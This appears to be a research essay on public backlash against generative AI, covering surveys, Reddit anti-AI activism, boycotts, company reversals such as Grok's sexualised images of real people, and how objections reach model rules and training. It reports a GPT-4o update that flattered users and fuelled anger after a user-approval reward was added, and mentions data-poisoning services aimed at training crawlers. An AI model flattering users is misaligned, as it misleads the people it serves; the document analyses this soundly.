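The 52 per cent recorded in June 2026 is a return to the 2023 level. The two-point rise since 2025 could be chance, since the 2026 survey alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nearly all the overall increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's launch. These figures give little support to the view that the many AI backlashes since 2024 reflect fast-growing public alarm.

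Although the total has held steady, concern has shifted toward younger adults. Since 2023 the share has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A company with mostly young customers could therefore be right to think that they have turned against AI, even though national opinion has hardly changed.

Enthusiasts are a small minority in these surveys, at 9 per cent. This counts against the claim that a silent majority has embraced AI, but it doesn't prove the opposite, because being concerned about AI in daily life is different from objecting to a particular product. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs, as 71 per cent of Americans now do, may still enjoy an AI advertisement. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that opposition varies greatly from one use of AI to another, so a company has to measure p for each product.

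American opinion is also a poor guide to the rest of the world. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked about it. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite Stanford University's AI Index, in which 55 per cent of people across 26 countries thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52 per cent in 2022. These results are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be more worried than excited about it.

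Switzerland had a shift similar to the American one. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that asked the same questions about AI in decision-making, one in early 2022 and one in the summer of 2023. Each surveyed about 1,500 people chosen to represent the population. The share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations surveyed. Two surveys can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change, and the questions weren't about advertisements or image generators. But the surveys included people who would never post about AI, and those people had also become warier.

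### From hostile posts to action on Reddit

Surveys include people who stay silent but measure little of what vocal people do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 messages posted in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Four of the communities discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it.

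The researchers called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. Strong criticism of an AI company didn't count unless it became insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, then compared their labels with those of several automated detectors. The best detector, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 79 per cent of the posts they had marked toxic, and they agreed with 73 per cent of its toxic labels. After removing deleted, empty and very short posts, they used it to label the remaining posts, roughly 336,000 in all.

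In the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 30.0 per cent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 per cent in general communities. The difference remained after correcting for the detector's errors. Toxic posts came from both sides, at rates of 35.6 per cent in pro-AI communities and 29.1 per cent in anti-AI ones, a difference that was not statistically significant between communities. In pro-AI communities, two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. A company that counted every hostile post about AI as a complaint would therefore count some of its own defenders as objectors.

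Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of posts in the polarised communities rose by 141 per cent during the controversy over ChatGPT's Ghibli-style pictures in March 2025. But the toxic share of posts stayed between about 28 and 32 per cent from February to April.

To study how people move from talk to action, the researchers searched for posts that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a specific way of resisting AI, and found 3,312. In the polarised communities, the most common method was image cloaking, which alters a picture in ways people barely notice so that AI models can't learn from it properly. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that do this, accounted for most of the mentions. Boycotts and moves to other services came up much less often, with 79 mentions of named campaigns or alternatives, 62 of them about Cara, a site for artists. However, the search relied heavily on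 tool names, so it missed most actions that involve no named tool, such as opting out of training.

Most posts about cloaking and similar tools only discussed them. The researchers read 465 whole threads about nine tools and found 57 in which somebody claimed to have deployed one. Almost half the anti-AI threads announcing a new tool also contained doubts about it.

Most people who posted about action did not post abuse. After the researchers allowed for how much each person posted and which community they mainly used, those who posted about action were less likely than others to have posted anything toxic. Their unadjusted rate was higher, at 27.4 per cent compared with 11.4 per cent of all authors, but they also posted more, which gave them more chances to be rude. A developer who reads only the angriest posts may therefore overlook people who discuss action calmly, such as an illustrator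 explaining how to cloak a portfolio.

The number of people behind an objection is a poor measure of what they can do about it. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. Its developer wrote more than half the posts in the Reddit community devoted to it. Yet Common Crawl, a public web archive from which AI developers draw training data, had stored 564 different documents from Poison Fountain and two similar tools. Zhang and colleagues traced the material into training datasets but didn't measure its effect on a finished model, so their study doesn't show that it has damaged one.

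### Using AI without approving of it

Woodbridge and O'Hare treat growing use as evidence of acceptance, and use has grown. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49 per cent of American adults in Pew's surveys had used chatbots by February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Pew changed the wording of the question, so the rise may not be exactly 16 points, but wording alone can't explain a rise that large.

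Disapproval hasn't fallen as use has grown. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that adults under 30 use AI more than older people and are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. Among the game developers in *Dream Machine*, the share using generative AI stayed at 36 per cent between 2025 and 2026, while the share with a negative view of it rose from 30 to 52 per cent.

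People have several reasons to use something they dislike. Thirty-eight per cent of employed Americans use chatbots for work, some presumably because their employer expects it or their rivals have become faster. A freelance translator who gives up AI on principle may lose clients to one who doesn't, without helping translators as a group. Other people use AI without making much of a choice. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and avoiding the summaries takes more effort than reading them.

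Even what people freely choose in the moment can differ from what they value. In the Twitter study, the algorithm picked tweets that users were likely to click on, like or reply to, yet users rated the political tweets it picked as less valuable than those in the chronological feed. An AI picture that annoys people into commenting would also count as a success if judged by engagement.

Staying away from AI is equally hard to interpret. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, six in ten give lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of privacy and accuracy. These people can hardly be counted as protesters. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that AI tracks made up 44 per cent of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer in April 2026 but less than 3 per cent of listening. Listeners may be avoiding AI music, or they may never come across songs that nobody has promoted.

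### Boycotts and sales

A boycott should be a better test than ordinary use, because people are deliberately giving something up. *Dream Machine* cites *Late Night with the Devil*, a 2024 horror film that included three AI-generated images. Critics online called for a boycott, but the film had a record opening for its distributor, and the book concludes that the controversy had no effect. Good sales show that a boycott didn't ruin the film, but they can't rule out a loss of, say, 5 per cent of the audience, because nobody knows how many tickets the film would have sold without the controversy.

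An outcry can mislead observers about whether people are buying more or less of a product. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American company that sells Latin American food, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, while supporters urged people to buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu compared the outcry with purchase data in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023). Calls for a boycott dominated both social media and news coverage, but Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

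Unlike the Goya boycott, some boycotts work. Bud Light lost its place as America's best-selling beer after conservatives boycotted it in 2023, and its drinkers could easily switch to a similar beer. With AI products, the ease of switching depends on the objection. Someone angry with OpenAI can move to another chatbot in minutes, but someone who objects to all chatbots has no acceptable chatbot to switch to. Goya also had political allies who were willing to buy its beans in solidarity, whereas few people seem likely to buy extra Coca-Cola to support generative AI.

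### When a small group should count for more

Even a perfect measure of p would give everyone the same weight, but an AI product rarely affects everyone equally. Suppose a tool for imitating actors gives 990 people in 1,000 a little amusement, worth one point each, and takes away the livelihoods of the other ten, a loss of 200 points each. Only 1 per cent of people object, but the losses come to 2,000 points and the gains to 990. The numbers are made up, and no one knows how to score such things exactly, but they show why a referendum on the tool could give the wrong answer even if only total welfare matters.

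Someone who thinks people have a right to control their own likeness wouldn't poll Sora's users to decide whether Bryan Cranston had a valid complaint. Performers also know things that most survey respondents don't, such as how studios negotiate and what happens to a contract once a replica exists.

This argument has limits. Performers also have a financial interest in keeping out competition, and the people who would gain from cheaper films are scattered, mostly unaware of the dispute and unlikely to post about it. A claim not to be copied deserves more protection than a claim never to face a cheaper rival, and unions tend to make both at once. Members of an affected group may also disagree with each other. *Dream Machine* cites a survey of more than 1,100 music creators in which 87 per cent of producers used AI tools, mostly for technical jobs such as cleaning up recordings, while only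 about a fifth used them to compose or write lyrics.

Performers are easy to hear because they have unions, agents and large followings. Other people with a strong claim may not be heard. A toddler whose photograph ends up in an image generator does not post comments or join a boycott, and Pew's surveys would also miss the child because they cover only adults.

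## What companies changed and what made them change it

Performers can easily draw attention to their objections, but a company can still ignore an objection. When a company does act, it may be responding to the number of complaints or to a threat of legal action or lost sales, or it may have little to lose by giving in. The table compares the main cases. Days are counted from the launch to the first change, except for Grok, where the count starts at the post that set off a surge in requests.

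The responses include apologies, withdrawals, changed defaults, reworded terms and defences of the product. Some companies also simply waited for the complaints to stop.

| Case | Days | Response | Afterwards | Who applied pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's "Crush" (May 2024) | 2 | Apology, television plans dropped | Film stayed online | Viewers, actors, a director |
| OpenAI's Sky voice (May 2024) | 6 | Withdrawal | No reversal known | Johansson and her lawyers |
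| Microsoft's Recall (May 2024) | 18 | Changed default, then a redesign | Released about ten months late | Security researchers, privacy specialists |
| Adobe's terms (June 2024) | About 14 | Reworded terms | Promise still in the October 2025 terms | Paying customers |
| Google's "Dear Sydney" (summer 2024) | 7 | Defence, then withdrawal from television | Film stayed on YouTube | Viewers |
| Coca-Cola's AI Christmas films (2024, 2025) | None | Defence | Live-action film in 2026, reason not given | Viewers, artists |
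| Removal of GPT-4o (August 2025) | About 1 | Promise to restore it for paying users | Retired six months later; OpenAI waited out the new protests | Users |
| Tilly Norwood (September 2025) | None | Defence | Lead role in a film | Actors, SAG-AFTRA |
| Sora 2, fictional characters (September 2025) | 3 | Promise to change the default | Sora closed in April 2026 | Studios, talent agencies |
| Sora 2, Martin Luther King Jr. | 16 | Withdrawal of his likeness | Sora closed in April 2026 | King's estate |
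| Sora 2, living people | 20 | Expression of regret, stronger filters | Rule loosened in March 2026 | Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, agencies |
| McDonald's Netherlands (December 2025) | 4 or fewer | Withdrawal | No reversal known | Viewers |
| Grok's images of real people (January 2026) | 8 | Blamed users, then added restrictions | Sexualised images kept appearing | Governments, regulators, Apple, campaigners |
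| Meta's Muse Image (July 2026) | 3 | Withdrawal of one feature | Image generator stayed | Users, campaigners, SAG-AFTRA, an agency |
| Google Earth's AI pictures (July 2026) | 1 | Withdrawal | Google promised stronger safeguards | Researchers, journalists |

In most of the quickest changes, the company gave up little. Google Earth worked well without its AI button, and Meta lost one feature of a larger tool. Microsoft took much longer to fix Recall, which was a selling point for a new line of computers. The speed of a response may therefore reflect what the company had to give up more than how seriously it took the objection.

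The company conceded something in 13 of the 15 rows, but this doesn't show how often complaints work, because journalists are more likely to write about a feature that a company withdraws than about complaints it ignores. To find out, researchers would have to collect complaints before looking up what the companies did.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

Grok has an account on X, the social network owned by its maker, xAI. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began flooding it with requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, the account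 posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated that 65 per cent were sexualised images of women, men or children. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, and from this it estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total. Some of these may have been legal in some countries. Australia's online safety regulator decided that the child-related examples it reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

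X first put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Irish Times (2026) compared this position to other social media firms' claim to be only a platform. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing. On 8 January X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying users.

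The number of images fell sharply, but the British prime minister's office said X had merely turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", as quoted in The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Four days later, people who paid nothing could still make images through the Grok tab on X's website and app despite the limit, according to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*.

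Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, on 10 and 11 January (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). On 12 January Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's qualifying worldwide revenue. California opened its own investigation on 14 January. Hours later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users (The Nightly, *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*). The Philippines had also blocked Grok, but it and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

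These restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Three senators and a coalition of 28 advocacy groups had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company did so, but Apple later told the senators in a letter that it had privately threatened to. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that X had "substantially resolved its violations" while the Grok app had not. Apple rejected an update to the Grok app and demanded more changes. It approved a later version, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

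Ofcom (2026) called X's January change "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit raided X's offices there on 3 February. Formal decisions have come much more slowly than the restrictions. Ofcom had issued no provisional finding by mid-October. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether Europe enforces the rules it already has. A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

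The restrictions reduced the problem without ending it. In January, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In April, according to Social Media Today, NBC News found dozens of sexual images and videos of real people, many showing pop stars and actors, that users had posted on X over the previous month. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok's platform.

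### Which pressure worked on X

Public anger alone did not make X change quickly. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. People who visit the site because they are appalled still count as visitors, so X may have seen the outcry partly as a success. India and France had also intervened by the time X imposed its first limit, so none of its changes followed public anger alone.

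The announcement of 14 January gives a better clue to why X changed Grok. X stopped all users of the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such pictures were illegal. People elsewhere were outraged too, so the second restriction looks like a response to legal risk.

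Apple's letter is the best evidence about how the threat of losing access affects companies. After weeks of criticism and several official investigations, xAI submitted a version of the Grok app that Apple still found unacceptable, then changed it after Apple rejected it. Apple made its threat in private, so xAI could not have been reacting to publicity about it. Apple could also act against xAI itself, whereas Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Social Media Today also credits Apple with X's change of course in mid-January, but that is a guess.

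In a smaller episode, a regulator got X to make a change without a public outcry. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) found that account holders who had not proved they were adults could sometimes see pornography on X. This fault had little to do with the reports that had caused the scandal. X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it, though X probably gave up much less by tightening an age check than by restricting a popular tool.

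Courts probably played little part in the January changes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January, the day after the broader restriction, though she had already said she was considering a lawsuit.

The outcry still mattered. Ofcom opened its case after "widespread reports", and the senators and campaigners might never have written to Apple without it. It probably worked mainly by alerting people who had power over X. Those people faced pressure too. Musk called the criticism an "excuse for censorship", and the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech", as Lawfare reported.

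Musk also argued that other AI tools could do the same thing. They could, but not on this scale or in public. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Still, restricting one service might just send people to another. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied spring 2025, when Mr. Deepfakes closed and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual intimate images. Posts on a 4chan board where people request such images rose well above the level predicted from comparison forums.

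That result is tentative, because its p-value was 0.10 and 4chan had been offline for 11 days just before the House vote. People who seek out a specialised forum are also more determined than people who type one line under a stranger's photograph because everyone else is doing it. The sharp fall in images after X's first limit suggests that many of Grok's users were casual.

### Crowds, unions and estates

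OpenAI made concessions over Sora to parties that could sue or bargain, including studios, talent agencies, a union and King's estate. Johansson also had lawyers. Ordinary users and organised performers complained about Muse Image at the same time, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days, too soon to separate the effects of the two groups' complaints.

Adobe is the clearest counterexample, because its customers had no union and had not sued, yet they got a promise in their contract. But they paid for subscriptions they could cancel. Payment may also explain why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for subscribers and not for free users. Customers can have leverage over a company even when they seem unorganised. Viewers of the McDonald's and Google advertisements had less leverage, but a company gives up little when it drops an advertisement that people already dislike.

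Particle6, by contrast, went ahead with the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood despite SAG-AFTRA's opposition. The union's power comes largely from its contract with the Hollywood studios, and Particle6 apparently had less to lose than the studios from the union's disapproval.

Recall and Google Earth don't fit this division well. In both cases, one knowledgeable person tried the product and published what happened. A demonstration that a common criminal tool could copy Recall's data was much harder for Microsoft to dismiss than complaints about a Christmas film were for Coca-Cola. This kind of evidence works for objections that someone can demonstrate, such as poor security, but helps less with the objection that children should write their own fan letters.

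Organised pressure did not guarantee a lasting change. Five months after its joint statement with SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI let users vouch for other people's consent. Adobe's clause, by contrast, was still in its terms 16 months after it appeared. It may have lasted because it was in a contract, where people would notice its removal, but one clause is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Learning by releasing

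Many of these companies released a product and corrected it after people objected. AI developers call this iterative deployment when they do it deliberately to learn from how people use a product. Altman defended the approach when he announced the new rule for Sora's characters in October 2025. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*, he wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before the launch, but that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize". He told people to expect "a very high rate of change" and some missteps, which OpenAI would try to fix very quickly. He said the company would experiment in Sora and then apply what it learned across its products.

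There is a good argument for releasing a product before every objection is resolved. A few hundred testers can't anticipate everything that millions of users will try, and people often don't know what they object to until they see it, as Cuppen argued about Dutch energy projects. A company that waited until nobody could object might never release anything, and would learn very little in the meantime.

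The main objection to learning from experience is that the people harmed by a mistake often never agreed to take part. Someone who finds GPT-5 too cold has chosen to use ChatGPT, but a woman whose photograph Grok undressed may never have used Grok. Correcting the product doesn't retrieve the pictures, either. If the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is right, Grok produced about 2,000 a day during the 11 days the sample covered, so each day of learning from experience did great harm.

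This harm was also foreseeable. Reports of people using Grok to undress women had appeared in May 2025, and websites devoted to fake sexual images had existed for years. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

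Iterative deployment depends on the company wanting to correct its product after release. A defender of the method could fairly say that xAI deployed Grok but did little to revise it. Grok's record engagement gave X a reason not to hurry with corrections. OpenAI was more careful about living people from the start, since Sora required their consent.

Sora fits Altman's argument less well than he acknowledged. OpenAI could have learned that studios wanted control over their characters by asking them months earlier, without releasing an app. Similarly, a journalist invited to try Google Earth's new button before launch would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) attributes such reversals to a two-year habit of putting generative AI into every product and releasing it quickly.

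A company can most easily defend releasing a product to learn from it when users bear most of the risk and the company can undo its mistakes, as with a chatbot's tone. When a product could harm people who don't use it, announcing it before release, as Microsoft did with Recall, is a safer way to learn.

### Amodei and Krugman on the public mood

In August 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted that the public had a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from him and other AI leaders were the main cause. In a statement reproduced in *5 posts tagged "ai-backlash"* (Willison, 2026), he called the hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, for reasons that go back decades, and always suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

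In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman lists five causes of the backlash, starting with the industry's own warnings. He recalls Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent within one to five years. Krugman thinks AI companies promoted such predictions to impress investors and frighten businesses into adopting AI quickly. His other four causes are that people feel employers and software companies force AI on them, data centres make its downsides visible, technology companies had already lost the public's trust, and people associate AI with very rich men who are gaining power.

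Krugman and Amodei therefore agree about distrust and disagree mainly about the warnings. Amodei has an obvious interest in playing down the warnings' effect, since some of the best-known ones were his. Pew's surveys support neither explanation on its own. Most of the rise in Americans' concern came in the months after ChatGPT's launch, well before the 2025 interview that Krugman cites, although AI leaders had issued other warnings by then. But Krugman says trust in technology companies had collapsed before that rise. Old distrust may have made people ready to think badly of AI, but it can't by itself explain why so many started to in those few months.

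Amodei thinks companies should respond to the backlash by delivering the benefits they have promised. He expects a cheerful marketing campaign to fail because people have heard too often that AI will cure cancer, but thinks "actually curing cancer" would work. Krugman doesn't set out a programme, but the first cause he gives for the backlash implies that companies should stop using predictions of mass unemployment to sell their products. That would be easy if the predictions were only a sales pitch, but if executives believe them, keeping quiet would deprive workers of a warning and give them good reason to distrust the companies later.

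Neither remedy would have prevented most of the backlashes in the table. Neither curing cancer nor staying silent about jobs would have made it acceptable for Grok to undress a stranger. Krugman's second cause, that people can't refuse AI, is much closer to what users said about Recall and Muse Image. A company can address that cause immediately by leaving a new feature off until someone asks for it.

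## Whether public objections reach the rules and training of AI models

Making a feature opt-in changes the product but not the AI model behind it. To change how the model behaves, a developer has to change the rules it writes for the model or the data it trains the model on. Developers publish some of the rules and very little of the data, so outsiders can only partly check whether an objection changed either.

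### Four places where an objection can land

A company can respond to an objection by changing a product setting, such as a default or the list of voices in a menu. It can tighten an output filter, which is separate software that blocks some of what a model produces. It can rewrite the model specification, which developers train their models to follow. Or it can change the preference data, the ratings and comparisons that determine which answers training rewards.

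The table follows one objection, to imitating a real person's voice or face, through all four.

| Place | Documented change | Evidence that objections caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Product setting | OpenAI removed the Sky voice, and Meta withdrew its Instagram feature | Strong: both acted within days of the criticism |
| Filter on outputs | OpenAI strengthened Sora's filters for living people | Strong: OpenAI announced this jointly with Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA |
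| Model specification | OpenAI added a rule about preset voices | Weak: the new voice feature needed rules anyway |
| Preference data | Not visible to outsiders | None either way |

OpenAI published the first draft of its specification in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) on 8 May 2024, five days before the demonstration that set off the dispute over Sky. The draft listed no rules or defaults on voices. By February 2025 the Model Spec included a rule that the model should always use its preset voice, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Johansson's complaint may have prompted the rule, but OpenAI may also have added it because any model that can talk needs rules for speech. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also covers accents, interruptions and microphone tests, which nobody had protested about.

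The rule on preset voices would not have helped Johansson, because Sky was a preset voice. The rule addresses the risk that the model might start to sound like somebody else mid-conversation. According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents, OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4o's safety document that the model could produce speech resembling real people, and restricted it to prevent unauthorised copying.

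Other rules in the October 2025 Spec are related to the objection but don't quite address it. The rule on respecting creators has examples about song lyrics and paywalled articles, and the privacy rule has examples about phone numbers and home addresses. In a comment on erotica, OpenAI promised a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes. That covers the most harmful kind of imitation, but Cranston and Johansson objected to a much milder kind.

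Preference data is the hardest of these to check because, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out, developers disclose little about how they align their models. More ratings also might not have protected Johansson. Altman wanted her voice because he thought people would find it comforting. If he was right, listeners comparing two voices might well have preferred the one that sounded like her, and their ratings wouldn't have shown whether she had agreed.

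### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' approval. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually detailed about what training rewards. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

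What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose there are only two, a main signal P and a user-approval signal U, and that approval has weight w:

reward = (1 − w)P + wU

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. Using invented scores, an honest reply gets 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one gets 0.5 on P and 0.9 on U. The honest reply has the higher total when w is 0.4, by 0.68 to 0.66, but the flattering reply does when w is 0.5, by 0.70 to 0.65. A modest change in weights can therefore reverse what training rewards, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

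OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

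A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a reply. A person who is told that their plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up, quit their job and regret both six months later, after the rating has been counted as approval. Each tester also saw only their own conversations. Praise seems less impressive once people compare conversations and find that everyone received it, and they are much more likely to do that after a public release.

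The *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, as saying that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, because a developer could treat a thumbs-down as a reason to investigate an answer without training the model to get thumbs-ups.

The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. Even when the written rules address a public objection, training can therefore still produce the behaviour people object to if the reward signal favours it. OpenAI changed its procedures after the rollback. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

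Preventing flattery doesn't settle how warm a chatbot should be, as OpenAI found when people protested the removal of GPT-4o that August. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can’t capture every preference".

### Asking the public directly

In 2023 Anthropic tried an approach that didn't depend on public outcry or clicks. It used its method of constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles and training rewards the ones it rates higher. Anthropic had drawn up its own list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and principles published by other AI laboratories. One principle, quoted in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, was to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive "to a non-western audience".

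Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on each other's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model Anthropic trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's list, and performed similarly in language and mathematics.

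The researchers left out statements that divided the participants. That is a sensible way to write a list most people can accept, but it removes the contested values. The sample also excluded everyone outside the United States.

In a more international study, *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read its Model Spec. It had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec, then compared the model's rankings with theirs.

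People agreed with the AI ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Ranking four replies means comparing six pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, they agreed on about five of the six. Random rankings would agree on about three. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and expressing uncertainty. The disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

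The 80 per cent figure may overstate how much the Spec contributed to the agreement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously trained the ranker with data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the ranker interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what the ranker had already learned about people's preferences.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes. Separately, an AI model looked for patterns in the responses, drafted changes and tested which ones brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read responses from millions of people.

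The company adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. Two months later the Spec included an example in which the model writes a paragraph calling "conversion therapy" outdated and harmful. This example fits the gap over pseudoscience and may have come from the study. The Spec still barred political messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups, and erotica outside contexts such as science, history and art.

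There were reasons not to simply follow the rankings. Someone who ranks a persuasive political letter highly is judging one letter, and isn't prompted to consider what happens when a campaign orders ten million of them. OpenAI admitted that participants had judged behaviour in isolation, without weighing such trade-offs. But it didn't ask them afterwards whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, which would have been fairly easy with 1,000 people.

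OpenAI also wrote that proposals to change a rule are less likely to succeed the more authority the rule has. The Spec's rules on creators and privacy are at its highest level, called "root", which neither users nor developers can override. So public input has the least influence over the rules most relevant to many of the backlashes. This protects people's rights from an unsympathetic majority but makes it harder for the public to get stronger rights.

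### The reasons OpenAI has given for changing the Spec

OpenAI cites public feedback as a reason for revising the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, it wrote that the Spec had evolved partly through feedback on the document and on its models' behaviour, and it linked this to iterative deployment. OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

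The October 2025 version gives a more specific example. OpenAI wrote that after the first draft, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI acknowledged that public opinion had an effect here, but these users and developers were asking it to permit more. Customers who want a feature can say exactly what would satisfy them, and the company gains by supplying it, whereas objectors usually want the company to give something up.

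The same version lists three goals, including protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". A backlash harms a company's reputation almost by definition, so this goal gives OpenAI a reason to respond even if it thinks the objectors are wrong. It also gives the company a reason to respond only to objections that many people hear about.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. To justify the revision, the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, first argues that as models become smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The new version's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports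 that the revision also adds defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms.

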